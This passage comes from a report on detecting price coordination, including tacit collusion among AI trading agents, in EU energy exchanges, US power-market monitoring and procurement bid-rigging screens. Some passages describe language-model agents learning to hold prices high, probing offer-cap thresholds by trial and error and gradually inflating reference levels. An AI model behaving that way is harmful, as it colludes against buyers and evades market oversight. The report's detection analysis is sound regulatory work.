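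The firm must also notify its national regulator and ACER that it uses algorithmic trading. The duty covers the firm's own software and software from outside vendors, such as the trading product PowerBot, which ACER gives as an example. The regulator may ask for a description of the strategy, the trading parameters, the limits and the tests. The firm must keep records for five years.

These provisions have two weaknesses as a means of detecting coordination. First, the notification goes to the authorities rather than the exchange, so the operator, which sees the orders, does not learn from it which members use agents or which of them share a vendor. Second, a description of the strategy is most informative when a person has written the pricing rule. For a language-model agent, the description may be little more than an instruction to maximise long-run profit, which was enough to produce high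 prices in experiments by Fish and colleagues.

Direct electronic access makes it even harder to tell who is behind an order. The account owner and the firm responsible for the trading strategy may be different, as ACER points out, so surveillance depends on both having registered correctly. Seven of the 17 supposed access providers that answered ACER's survey turned out not to be providers.

### ACER's assessment of the intermediaries

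ACER must publish a report every year on how well intermediaries carry out these duties. For the 2026 edition, it sent 64 questions to 293 intermediaries in November 2025. About a quarter answered, but they arranged almost 91 percent of the volume traded on organised energy marketplaces in the EU.

ACER used 29 of the questions to calculate a capability score. Governance, procedures and software each count for 30 percent, and the intermediary's assessment of its own detection counts for 10 percent. Scores ranged from 8 to 91 percent. The average was 69 percent, five points higher than a year earlier, but some of the respondents were different. The score mostly measures what intermediaries say they have, and firms that know their regulator will read the answers have a reason to overstate it.

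The answers about independence are mixed. Almost 90 percent of intermediaries said that management could not influence or block a report to the authorities. But only 12 percent have staff who work exclusively on surveillance, and more than a third can remove surveillance staff from their duties without their consent, so a manager who cannot stop a report may still be able to reassign the person who writes it. In its previous report, published in May 2025, ACER found that management interfered directly in about half of the surveillance functions that intermediaries ran themselves.

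ACER also scored effectiveness for the first time, and here the results were much lower:

| Intermediaries, as scored by ACER | Capability | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy exchanges | 73% | 35.2% |
| Brokers | 73% | 17.0% |
| Grid operators | 68% | 23.4%* |
| Providers of direct electronic access | 63% | 14.4% |
| All | 69% | 24.6% |

*Includes capacity platforms, which had a capability score of 65%.

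STORs count for 65 percent of the effectiveness score. The other 35 percent comes from survey answers about how the intermediary vets and questions its clients. ACER started with 168 STORs about trading between July 2024 and June 2025. It reduced the count to 88 to allow for reports that lacked thorough analysis, and then to 72.8 to allow for incomplete ones. An intermediary lost up to one point if somebody else reported conduct that it could have noticed, and up to half a point if ACER's own system had raised flags that its reports did not reflect. The results ranged from −0.7 to 8.6 points, which ACER converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

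STOR score = 100 × (points + 0.7) / (8.6 + 0.7)

An exchange with 4 points therefore has a STOR score of 50.5. If it also scores 60 for its dealings with clients, its effectiveness is 0.65 × 50.5 + 0.35 × 60, or about 54 percent. With the same client score but no STORs, its effectiveness would be 21 percent.

This is a weak proxy for what ACER wants to know. The scale compares each intermediary with the one that earned the most points, so an average of 24.6 percent does not mean that intermediaries catch a quarter of all abuse. An exchange with no abuse to report cannot score above 35 percent, however carefully it monitors trading. Perversely, missing a case can raise an intermediary's score. An intermediary with no STORs gets a STOR score of about 5 if it loses 0.2 points for a missed case, but 0 if it has no deductions.

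More seriously, the score does not measure what happens before a report. An exchange that investigates fifty flags and rightly dismisses them all will have filed no reports, just like one that never opens them. ACER acknowledges this limitation and says it cannot currently audit so many intermediaries individually.

In the survey, 65 intermediaries said they had a procedure for notifying the authorities, but only 30 intermediaries filed a relevant STOR in the year ACER examined. Some of the others may have had nothing to report or may have used another channel. ACER also suggests that some set their threshold for suspicion too high, overestimate how well their own surveillance works or are unsure what they have to report. It sees no indication that significant breaches are going unnoticed.

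None of the averages is weighted by size, although ACER found in 2025 that six intermediaries handled 90 percent of the volume. Larger intermediaries tend to score better, so surveillance of most trading is probably better than the averages suggest.

For coordination, the kinds of conduct the intermediaries can detect matter more than the number of reports they file. They rated themselves best at detecting conduct such as layering and erroneous orders, which is visible in one trader's orders. They gave themselves some of their lowest ratings for detecting withheld capacity, which requires information about power plants and costs. About a fifth rely mainly on general tools such as Microsoft Office. ACER (2026) reports that 73 percent of 70 voters at a June 2026 workshop agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including AI. Better software would help exchanges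 compare many firms' orders, but someone would still have to decide which patterns are suspicious.

### Where tacit coordination falls

The European Union's definition of market manipulation includes orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and deception that has the same effect. It also includes the securing of a price at an "artificial level" by one person or by "persons acting in collaboration".

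Explicit agreements seem to fit this last part. If two battery owners promise each other not to sell below €90, they are collaborating to fix a price that competition would have pushed lower. ACER's guidance on wash trades, which are sham trades with no change in ownership or risk, also covers transfers between parties "acting in concert or collusion", according to Mondo Visione's *ACER Publishes The First Of A Series Of Guidance Notes* (2017). Competition law also prohibits the owners' agreement, and REMIT expressly leaves competition law unaffected, so both can apply. Ihasz and Toth discuss the example of a producer that withholds a power plant, and leave it to the enforcing authority to consider which law is the right one.

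Now suppose that the owners have had no contact, and that their agents keep the price at €90 because each has learned that the other would match a cut. Each battery really will sell at €90, so the offers involve no false signal or deception. (That would change if the agents signalled to each other with orders they intended to cancel.) The remaining possibility is manipulation through an artificial price. REMIT defines neither "collaboration" nor "artificial price". In ordinary language, collaboration means working together, not just watching a rival and reacting. An economist might call any price above the competitive level artificial, but prices can also rise far above a seller's costs simply because power is scarce.

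The lack of intent is less of an obstacle, because this part of the definition depends on the conduct's actual or likely effect. Energy Trading Regulation's *ACER issues guidance on wash trades* interprets ACER's note to mean that even unintended misleading price signals can breach Article 5. An owner could not rely only on never having told its agent to coordinate. If a regulator showed that the agent had secured an artificial price, the owner would have to prove that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

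A regulator might also avoid the question of collaboration by pursuing each firm separately, since one person acting alone can manipulate a price. ACER lists capacity withholding among the manipulative behaviours that intermediaries should be able to detect. Pursuing firms separately would suit a case against a wind farm operator that holds back 10 megawatt-hours to raise the price for everyone, but it would be harder to use against two battery operators that offer all their power at €90.

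Tacit coordination through genuine offers is therefore probably not manipulation, and it does not seem to breach competition law either if the firms have had no contact. This is not settled, because a regulator could argue that agents whose offers depend on each other's are acting in collaboration.

An exchange cannot tell from its order book whether two firms have been in contact. If their prices stay high together and neither costs nor demand explains it, the exchange may reasonably suspect collaboration and file a STOR, even if the regulator later finds that the agents only reacted to each other. If the exchange decides instead that the matter belongs to competition law, Article 15 does not require it to tell anyone. National energy regulators must set up ways to share trading data with competition authorities, but those authorities would have to find the pattern themselves.

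Financial venues face the same uncertainty. Article 15 is modelled on financial-market law, as the Austrian energy regulator E-Control explains. Its counterpart is Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which requires trading venues to detect and report suspected insider dealing and manipulation. Some energy derivatives fall under both laws. Energy and financial regulators discussed trends in manipulation by algorithms at a joint forum in November 2025, according to ACER (2025). The 2024 revision changed REMIT's definition of manipulation to align it with the financial one, so a court ruling in one field on what "collaboration" between trading algorithms means would probably carry weight in the other.

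## Independent market monitors in American power markets

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires the regional operators it has approved to have a market monitoring unit. These units have a wider job than a European exchange's surveillance staff because they report on how well the whole market works, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Several operators also cap sellers' offers when a few sellers together could dictate the price, without first establishing that those sellers coordinated.

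Each of these operators runs a region's transmission grid and power auctions. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It had 1,111 members at the end of 2025 and billed them $80.49 billion that year, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the outside company that serves as PJM's monitor.

### What a monitor must do and may not do

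The present rules date from Order 719, which FERC issued in October 2008 and confirmed in *Wholesale Competition in Regions with Organized Electric Markets* (2009). The rules, now in section 35.28(g)(3) of title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, give every monitor three core functions. The monitor evaluates existing and proposed market rules and recommends changes. It reports on the market's performance at least quarterly, with a fuller report each year. It also notifies FERC's enforcement staff of behaviour that may need investigation, including the market operator's own.

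A monitor must refer a case to FERC when it has reason to believe that a "market violation" has occurred. As with a European STOR, the monitor needs credible information but not proof. In the referral, it names the firms, the dates, the rule and the conduct, and gives an estimate of the economic effect if it has one. The monitor must then stop investigating that case unless FERC asks it to continue, though it may watch for the conduct to recur.

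Market violations include manipulation and breaches of FERC's rules or of the operator's tariff, the rulebook that the operator files with FERC. Manipulation requires intent, which Monitoring Analytics notes it has to infer from market data. An owner who told a battery's agent only to maximise profit probably did not intend to deceive anyone, so tacit coordination is even harder to treat as manipulation here than under REMIT, where part of the definition depends on the effect.

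The monitor has another route, however. It must also tell FERC about flaws in the market's design that a change of rules could fix. If agents learned to keep prices high because the operator published rivals' offers too soon, the monitor could report the publication rule as a flaw without accusing any firm. If it thinks that traders could exploit a flaw once they heard of it, it must confine the report to the operator and FERC. (FERC itself normally requires operators to publish offers within three months, with the bidders' names masked, so agents already have a good deal of data to learn from.)

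A monitor cannot fine anyone or put its own rule proposals into effect. It may not help the operator administer the tariff, although FERC's *Policy Statement on Market Monitoring Units* (2005) still listed this as one of a monitor's tasks. With one exception, it may not cap offers before the auction, a practice FERC calls prospective mitigation. But it may supply the cost estimates the operator uses to set the caps, and the operator may let it correct the results afterwards.

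An internal monitor is a department of the operator, while an external monitor is a separate company under contract. Some operators have a hybrid arrangement with both. The exception on capping allows a hybrid's internal monitor to cap offers if the external one checks the quality of its work. Both types have a right to complete access to the operator's market databases, and the operator may not alter their reports or dictate their conclusions. A monitor that performs any core function must report to the operator's board, excluding its management members, or to an independent committee of the board. The monitor's staff may not trade in the market, hold a material financial interest in a participant or accept more than trivial gifts from one.

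An internal monitor's staff work close to the people who write the rules and run the software, which helps them understand both, but they depend on the operator for salaries and promotions. An external monitor's staff have a different employer, although that employer needs the operator to renew its contract.

### The three-pivotal-supplier test

A supplier is pivotal if the market cannot meet demand without it. PJM applies this idea to three suppliers at a time. Let S be total supply, D demand, s₁ and s₂ the supply of the two largest other suppliers, and sₜ that of the supplier under test:

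score = (S − s₁ − s₂ − sₜ) / D

A supplier with a score of 1 or less fails. Suppose demand in one area is 100 megawatts, total supply is 210, and the three largest suppliers have 40, 35 and 30. The rest of the market has 105, so each of the three scores 1.05 and passes. If outages at smaller plants reduce total supply to 180, the rest of the market has 75, so each of the three scores 0.75 and fails.

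In the second case, buyers could do without any two of the three suppliers, since 105 megawatts would remain without the two largest. Only the three together can leave demand unmet. To exploit this fully, they would have to coordinate at least enough that none undercuts the others. PJM doesn't investigate whether they do. A small supplier can also fail the test. One with 10 megawatts scores (180 − 40 − 35 − 10) / 100, or 0.95.

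In the energy market, PJM runs the test when a bottleneck in the grid leaves only certain plants able to serve an area. Suppliers submit a price-based offer, which they choose, and a cost-based offer, which should reflect the plant's short-run marginal cost. If a supplier fails the test, PJM's software uses the lower offer. A plant that costs $40 a megawatt-hour to run and asks for $90 then enters the auction at $40. It still receives the market price if a more expensive plant sets that price.

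Tests based on pivotal suppliers often give different results from ordinary measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, averaged 714 in PJM's energy market in 2025. Fourteen suppliers of equal size would produce about the same figure, and FERC's standards class such a market as unconcentrated. Yet Monitoring Analytics used a pivotal supplier test and found that the structure of the day-ahead market as a whole was not competitive on 95.3 percent of days. PJM has no rule that caps offers in that situation. Its caps deal with local bottlenecks, and Monitoring Analytics wants rules for the whole energy market too.

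### The conduct-and-impact test

Operators in New York, New England and the Midwest use a different test, which starts from a plant's offer instead of the market's structure. Each plant has a reference level, an estimate of the price its owner would ask under competition. The conduct part of the test compares the offer with that level, and the impact part measures how much the offer changes the market price.

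Suppose the reference level is $40, the conduct threshold is $50 and the impact threshold is $25. (Real thresholds vary between operators and areas.) An offer of $95 fails the conduct test because it exceeds the reference level by $55. The operator then calculates the market price with the offer at $95 and again with it at $40. If the two prices differ by more than $25, the operator replaces the offer with $40. If not, the offer stands, because it does buyers little harm.

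An operator concerned about coordination should run the impact part of the test on all the suspicious offers at once, because replacing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts, three sellers offer 20 each at $95, and other sellers offer 70 in total at $40. If the operator replaces one of the three $95 offers with a $40 offer, the cheaper offers add up to 90 megawatts. Buyers still need 10 megawatts at $95, so the price does not change, and none of the three offers has any impact when tested alone. If the operator replaces all three, the price falls to $40.

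### Caps without proof of coordination

An operator that uses these tests does not need to prove agreement or intent, which are the hardest things to prove about AI agents. The tests give the same result whether the agents exchanged messages, learned to match each other or run on the same model, and the operator does not have to see the agents' instructions or understand their reasoning. The operator also acts before the price is final, whereas a European exchange that files a STOR acts weeks afterwards.

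False alarms also do less harm than in an investigation, because nobody accuses the supplier of anything and a supplier that would have offered its power at cost anyway loses nothing from the cap. This holds only if the cost estimate is right. The plant may have to run at a loss if the estimate is too low, and the cap has little effect if it is too high.

Good estimates take a lot of work even for conventional plants. Monitoring Analytics evaluates every unit's fuel cost policy, which sets out how the owner calculates its fuel costs. It still considers the rules on cost-based offers inaccurate. It also found that some suppliers that failed the test could still exercise market power because PJM's software did not use their cost-based offers. In its view, PJM and FERC have so far failed to fix this.

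A battery's costs are harder to assess because its main cost of selling now is losing the chance to sell the same power later, which depends on a forecast. If its agent forecasts an evening price of $90, asking for $90 at noon is competitive. But if the forecast is $90 because rivals' agents have kept evening prices at that level, the "cost" already includes the effect of coordination. The operator would have to decide what the evening price would be without it.

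Both tests also need a well-defined product. A megawatt-hour delivered to a given area in a given hour is the same whoever generates it, and the operator knows the capacity of each plant. On a procurement platform, each contract may be different, and the operator may not know how many firms could have done the work. In an ad auction, the suspected coordination is among buyers who bid too little, and there is no record comparable to a generator's fuel bill that shows what a slot was worth to them. The tests would therefore be hard to apply in either market, except perhaps where a public body repeatedly buys a standard product such as road salt.

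Even in power markets, agents could coordinate in ways that the tests miss. Testing three suppliers together is a convention, and four agents may also keep prices high, as they did in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. In the example with 210 megawatts of supply, the three largest suppliers pass because the others have 105 megawatts, enough to meet the demand of 100. But if the fourth-largest has 25 of those megawatts, only 80 remain without the four.

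The score would also be misleading if rivals had a common bidder. If the suppliers with 35 and 30 megawatts used the same one, counting them as a single supplier with 65 megawatts, alongside those with 40 and 25, would lower the score from 1.05 to (210 − 65 − 40 − 25) / 100, or 0.8. This change to the test would be easy, but the operator would need to know who bids for whom.

Conduct thresholds have a different weakness. With a reference level of $40 and a threshold of $50, any offer up to $90 passes the conduct test. A learning agent could find this limit by trial and error, and several agents with similar plants would find similar limits. They might then all settle on prices at the limit. If the operator calculates reference levels from a plant's past accepted offers, agents could also raise those levels over time by gradually raising their offers.

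PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has so far shown little sign of treating coordination among AI agents as a separate problem. Its report on 2025 does not discuss trading algorithms or coordinated offers in its review of the year, its conclusions on each market or its description of the monitor's role. The monitor defines participant behaviour as the actions of individual participants and judges it mainly by how far offers exceed costs. By that standard, the energy market's results were competitive. The plants that set the price generally made offers at or close to marginal cost, although some participants withheld power by asking too much for it. Monitoring Analytics attributes $1.20 of the year's $16.99 increase in the average price per megawatt-hour to market power. These findings would include the effect of any coordination between agents, but would not distinguish it from the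 effect of several firms each using their own market power.

### Disputes over independence

A monitor that can criticise the operator is useful only if the operator cannot silence it. PJM's monitor was originally an internal department led by the economist Joseph Bowring. *Pulling An Inside Job*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, reports that Bowring ended his remarks at a FERC conference in April 2007 by saying "we have not been permitted to be independent". Consumer advocates and state regulators then filed complaints against PJM.

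FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) examines each of Bowring's allegations. He said PJM's chief operating officer had ordered him to remove the section of his annual report that found a lack of structural competition in the market for regulation, the small adjustments that keep the grid stable. The analysis stayed in, but Bowring replaced his conclusion with a promise of a later recommendation. He also alleged that PJM had targeted two of his staff for transfer, proposed putting the head of its markets department in charge of his database, and stopped him from doing an analysis that New Jersey's regulator wanted.

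After reviewing more than 2,700 pages of documents, FERC found that PJM had not violated its tariff. One transferred employee had denied being intimidated, the database proposal had not gone ahead, and the tariff did not explicitly authorize the monitor to do the New Jersey analysis. FERC also gave weight to the absence of any alleged violation in Bowring's formal statements, although he had alleged one in a January email. That seems a weak reason, since he was still PJM's employee. But FERC found "significant tension" with management that could compromise the monitor's work, and it sent the parties to negotiate.

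The parties agreed to make the monitor external. Bowring founded Monitoring Analytics, which received a six-year contract and an initial annual budget of about $9.3 million, which PJM's customers pay. Under FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008), nobody may preview, edit or delay the monitor's findings. PJM's board reviews the budget and can propose to end the contract, but FERC must first find the termination justified and approve the process for choosing a successor. The monitor now publishes the kind of conclusion that Bowring had left out. In its report on 2025, it rated the structure of the regulation market as not competitive because the market failed the three-pivotal-supplier test in 89 percent of hours.

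Southwest Power Pool (SPP), an operator in the central United States, kept its market monitor internal. *Lessons Unlearned*, an RTO Insider series on the dispute, reported that two former monitors said SPP had fired them for voicing concerns. RTO Insider also found that, until about 18 months before publication, the monitoring unit had generally filed testimony only as part of SPP's own filings.

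In an audit published in 2016, FERC's staff found that SPP executives had attended the market monitor's meetings with its oversight committee and had been "inappropriately involved" in evaluating the monitor's director, approving its budget and adjusting its staff's pay, according to Utility Dive. SPP accepted the recommendations but stressed that the auditors had found no case of improper influence. The lack of such a finding offers limited reassurance, because RTO Insider reports that FERC ended the inquiry without interviewing a key witness, Joshua W. Martin III of the oversight committee. Executives who help set a monitor's pay may also be able to influence its work without giving an explicit order. SPP (2025) describes the unit as having a reporting structure separate from the operator's.

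The SPP unit still did useful work as an internal monitor. In August 2015 it reported that traders were continuing to bid for congestion rights between electrically equivalent points, despite a ban. FERC's staff later alleged that one company, Saracen Energy Midwest, had violated the ban, as Bracewell's *FERC Notice of Alleged Violation Foreshadowed by Market Monitor Report* recounts.

Conflicts between PJM and its market monitor continued after the monitor became external. PJM approves each generator's fuel cost policy, and the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, sometimes disagrees with its decision. PJM asked FERC to confirm that the monitor could not file a complaint against PJM over such a disagreement. It argued that its board, which oversees the monitor's budget, would otherwise be responsible for both sides of a case. FERC refused in April 2019 and again that August in its *Order on Rehearing*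 (2019). FERC held that the tariff lets the monitor start proceedings over possible market power and does not limit whom they can be against. It added that the monitor already filed protests against PJM's proposals without preventing the board from doing its job.

The ruling rests on the wording of PJM's tariff, so monitors elsewhere do not automatically have the same right. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* suggests that they could still cite it as a precedent. Commissioner Richard Glick would have gone further. He thought monitors are often uniquely well placed to identify design flaws and assemble the evidence, and saw no reason to exclude them from the broad group that may complain to FERC.

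The contract remains a source of pressure. In December 2024, PJM (2024) asked FERC to accept a new agreement with Monitoring Analytics for 2026 to 2031. The agreement followed consultations with states and market participants, and a FERC mediator was involved. The main change is a list of 13 criteria for the head of the monitor, including expert knowledge of market power and manipulation, a commitment to independent monitoring and, ideally, ten years' experience in power markets. None of the criteria mentions trading algorithms or AI.

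## Statistical tests for bid rigging on procurement platforms

Operators of American power markets can cap an offer because they know roughly what each plant costs to run. Operators of procurement platforms seldom know what a bridge or a school roof should cost, but they have all the losing offers. Economists and competition authorities have developed statistical tests, called screens, that compare these offers with one another to look for bid rigging, which is collusion among suppliers over who wins a contract and at what price.

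*Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) summarises the four forms of bid rigging that the OECD distinguishes. In cover bidding, firms submit bids that they intend to lose. In bid suppression, they refrain from bidding or withdraw their bids. In bid rotation, they take turns winning, and in market allocation, they divide up customers or territories. A cartel can combine these forms. Cover bidding leaves the most evidence in a single tender because the losing bids can be examined.

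### What a cartel does to the bids

From January 1999 to March 2005, almost all the road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to share out contracts under a written agreement of thirteen articles. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) reconstruct the scheme in *Swimming in Dark Water*. Each firm calculated a bid before the meeting. The group then chose a winner, and firms whose bids were too low raised them. These cover bids had to look justified on paper and be high enough not to threaten the chosen firm.

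Such an arrangement tends to change the bids in two ways. Honest bids vary because firms have different costs and make different guesses about the work. Cover bids start from an agreed price, so they often lie close together. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. The winner also stands apart, because the losers keep a safe distance from its bid but not from each other's. With b₁ as the lowest bid and b₂ as the second lowest, one screen for this is

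gap ratio = (b₂ − b₁) / average gap between neighbouring losing bids

*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) reports both measures for markets in several countries. In a Swiss market where every bidder belonged to the cartel, the median coefficient of variation was 3.1 percent in rigged tenders and 8.3 percent in honest ones, and the median gap ratio was 5.0 in rigged tenders and 0.7 in honest ones. The difference is often much smaller. In the Swiss market with the most tenders, the median coefficient of variation was 4.6 percent in rigged tenders and 6.5 percent in honest ones, and the median gap ratios were 1.2 and 0.8, respectively.

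Suppose a screen flags a tender if the coefficient of variation is below 5 percent and the gap ratio is above 2. Here are four invented tenders:

| Tender | Bids (€ thousand) | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 104, 113, 121 | 8.6% | 0.5 | No |
| B | 118, 124, 125, 126 | 2.9% | 6.0 | Yes |
| C | 98, 99, 100, 101 | 1.3% | 1.0 | No |
| D | 118, 124, 125, 126, 150 | 9.6% | 0.7 | No |

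The bids in tender B have a mean of 123.25 and a standard deviation of 3.59, so their coefficient of variation is 2.9 percent. The second-lowest bid is 6 above the lowest, while consecutive losing bids are only 1 apart. A screen based only on variance would flag tender C, although its bids could come from four honest suppliers that buy the same materials at the same list price.

Tender D adds an honest outsider's bid of 150 to the bids in tender B, which is enough to hide the cartel from both measures. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) addresses this problem by calculating each screen for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. Tender D has fifteen such groups. One of them consists of the four bids from tender B, where the pattern is visible again.

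### Patterns over many tenders

In tender B the runner-up bid 5 percent more than the winner, which is unremarkable in one tender. But it would be odd if, over hundreds of tenders, the runner-up were almost never within 3 percent of the winner. A winner that bid €100,000 could then have bid €102,000 and still have won nearly every time, so a firm bidding independently would soon raise its price. In a cartel the gap may persist, because the other members keep their bids far enough above the chosen winner's to avoid winning by accident. Chassang and co-authors looked for this shortage of narrow losses. Wallimann and colleagues explain that such gaps in the distribution of bids should not occur systematically in a competitive market. An advantage of the test is that it needs no estimate of anyone's costs.

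Rotation is harder to interpret. Three firms that win in the order A, B, C, A, B, C may be taking turns. They may also be bidding independently, since a builder that has just won a large contract has less spare capacity and may bid higher next time. A rotation screen might also have found little in Ticino, where the cartel gave contracts mainly to the firms with the lowest costs. Once Imhof, Madies and Huber had allowed for costs such as the distance to the site, the time since a firm's last win added little to their prediction of the winner.

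Because the cartel's bids followed costs so closely, they also largely evaded a more elaborate test, which checks whether two firms' bids are still correlated after allowing for each firm's costs. The test caught only 17 of 103 pairs of cartel members. Imhof, Madies and Huber think simpler screens of the bid distribution would probably have detected the cartel, which raised prices by an estimated 45 percent or more. Comparing bids with the official cost estimates would not have helped, because the engineers had come to treat the cartel's prices as normal. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates.

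Some screens do not need the losing prices. Villamil and Kertész used only the names of the bidders and winners in 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025. For each pair of firms, they counted how often one won when both took part, and calculated how likely that result would be if every bidder had the same chance of winning. For example, a firm that met a certain rival in three tenders, each with 15 bidders, would have a 1 in 3,375 chance of winning all three. In one pair that met in 171 tenders, one firm won 164 and the other won none.

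After correction for the large number of comparisons, 8,728 lopsided relationships remained, and 22 percent of the contested tenders examined involved at least one. The department had referred three of its offices to the competition authority for suspected bid rigging, and two of them were among the twelve offices with the highest share of such tenders in 2023–2025. This overlap is encouraging but not proof, because the assumption of equal chances is wrong wherever one firm is cheaper than another.

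### Machine-learning screens

A threshold such as 5 percent that works in one market may fail in another. Machine-learning screens are instead trained to combine several measures, using past tenders labelled as rigged or honest. An early version by Huber and Imhof classified 84 percent of tenders correctly when the cartel included every bidder. Wallimann and colleagues tested this approach on Swiss tenders that included bidders outside the cartel. It was right in 61 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the sample, and calculating the measures for groups of bids raised the range to 67 to 84 percent. An older method with two fixed thresholds detected only 8 to 14 percent of the rigged tenders that included outsiders.

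*Collusion detection in public procurement auctions with machine learning algorithms* (García Rodríguez et al., 2022) tests eleven algorithms on cartel data from Brazil, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. It reports reasonable detection rates even with very little information, although the algorithms need many past auctions for calibration. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) classifies groups of bidders instead of tenders, with 90 percent accuracy on Swiss, Japanese and Italian data.

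Most platforms have no collection of proven cartels to learn from, so they would have to use a model trained elsewhere. Imhof, Viklund and Huber tested this by training a model on all their markets but one and applying it to the one left out. Their model links tenders that have similar bidders and took place close together in time, so that a suspicious tender also makes its neighbours look more suspicious. It was right in 91 percent of cases on average across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, and 84 percent when they added Brazil, Finland and Sweden. The averages conceal large differences:

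| Market left out of the training data | Rigged tenders caught | Honest tenders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, category B contracts | 99% | 4% |
| Switzerland, market A | 81% | 1% |
| Finland | 82% | 32% |
| Sweden | 71% | 28% |
| Brazil | 50% | 22% |
| Ohio school milk | 22% | 27% |

All these markets except Ohio's milk market are in construction. In Ohio, the model flagged 230 tenders, 44 of them correctly (19 percent). Since 22 percent of the tenders were rigged, choosing tenders at random would have done slightly better. Most of the milk tenders had only three bids, and cartel members may often have chosen not to bid instead of submitting cover bids.

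Even the better figures are somewhat optimistic. Imhof, Viklund and Huber report results from the model settings that performed best on the markets left out, which an authority screening a new market could not know in advance. With other settings, average accuracy on the eight markets fell as low as 79 percent. The labels are also uncertain, because Japan's competition authority established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets. The researchers treated earlier tenders in the other three as rigged because of strong signs of collusion. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway procurement, warns against using algorithms trained on other countries' data.

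The same measures may be useful to power exchanges. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) applies twelve of them to the prices power plants ask for starting up and finds that most differ significantly between collusive and other periods.

### Why most flags are wrong

Imhof, Viklund and Huber chose eleven markets with known cartels for training, so more than half of the tenders in their training data were rigged. The share is probably far lower on an ordinary platform, so a flagged tender there would be less likely to be rigged.

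Suppose a platform handles 10,000 tenders, of which 5 percent, or 500, are rigged. A screen catches 85 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones. It therefore raises 425 correct flags and 950 false ones. Of the 1,375 flags, only 31 percent are right. In general, if p is the share of tenders that are rigged, c the share of those that the screen catches and f the share of honest tenders that it wrongly flags, then

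share of flags that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

If half of the tenders were rigged, the same screen would be right 89 percent of the time. If 5 percent were rigged and the screen had the error rates from Finland, it would raise about 3,400 flags, and only 12 percent of them would be correct.

A flag that is right 31 percent of the time still justifies a closer look, because only 5 percent of all tenders are rigged, and less than 1 percent of those the screen did not flag. The platform can check whether supposed rivals logged in from the same office, whether their documents share an author or the same spelling mistakes, and whether the winner subcontracts work to the losers. It can also run the screen on other tenders with the same bidders. If those bidders rig either all of their tenders or none, and the screen's errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability from 31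 to 79 percent. But the errors are often not independent. The suppliers in tender C, for example, would submit similar bids every time for the same innocent reason.

A single flag doesn't justify rejecting an offer or warning other buyers about a firm. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement lets a buyer exclude a supplier when there are sufficiently plausible indications that it has agreed with others to distort competition. A flag with a two-in-three chance of being wrong can hardly meet that standard. Competition authorities also need more than a general suspicion about a market before they search a firm's offices. Imhof, Viklund and Huber therefore prefer screens that point to particular tenders and bidders.

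Many energy exchanges ask a member to explain suspicious orders. The OECD's guidelines on bid rigging instead advise buyers to keep the records and contact the competition authority, without discussing their suspicions with the bidders, who might destroy evidence.

Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, propose using flags to change the auction itself. A seller of several identical items sets one price based on the bids of apparently honest buyers and serves those buyers first. Suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. They find that wrongly suspecting an honest bidder does more damage than missing a colluder. The design works poorly for most procurement, because a tender for a single contract leaves nothing for the suspected colluders, so a false flag would in effect exclude an honest firm.

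### Who runs screens, and who must report

The clearest documented success comes from Switzerland. Its competition commission made bid rigging a priority in 2008 and developed its own screens so that it would depend less on informants. According to Wallimann and colleagues, a statistical analysis pointed to road builders in See-Gaster, one of eight regions in the canton of St Gallen. The commission opened an investigation in 2013, essentially on that basis, and in 2016 it fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs. Even so, many procurement cases start with a whistleblower or a cartel member seeking leniency, as Imhof, Madies and Huber acknowledge. (Imhof works for the commission, so much of the research on these screens comes from inside an authority that uses them.)

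Other authorities use simpler indicators. According to Villamil and Kertész, the OECD has documented screens in Brazil, South Korea and Denmark that compare how often firms win or how they perform against particular competitors. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has had an automated system since 2006. It collects tender data from public buyers and scores tenders on signs such as few bidders or a winning price close to the buyer's estimate. The Ticino case is a reason for some caution about the price sign, because the estimate may already include a cartel's overcharge.

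Some buyers run their own screens. In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published free screening software for public buyers. The German railway company uses structural screens, according to *On suspicious tracks*. These examine market features that make collusion easier, such as a uniform product or few suppliers, rather than the bids. A buyer knows its contracts better than an authority does and has the losing offers immediately. But its own staff may be involved in the collusion. In one of the Philippine cases, the competition authority found preliminary evidence that district officials had helped contractors decide winners and losers in advance. Someone outside the purchasing office should therefore also receive the flags.

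Public buyers' legal duties are narrower than those of European energy exchanges. Under US federal law, an agency head who considers that a bid shows evidence of an antitrust violation must refer it to the Attorney General. Spain's public contracts law requires purchasing bodies to notify the competition authority of signs of collusion. Neither law requires buyers to maintain effective systems for detecting collusion, as REMIT requires of energy exchanges, so a buyer that never runs a screen may have nothing to report. These duties also fall on the buyer, not on a private company that runs the platform for it, even if only that company has the log-in records.

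### Would the screens recognise AI bidders?

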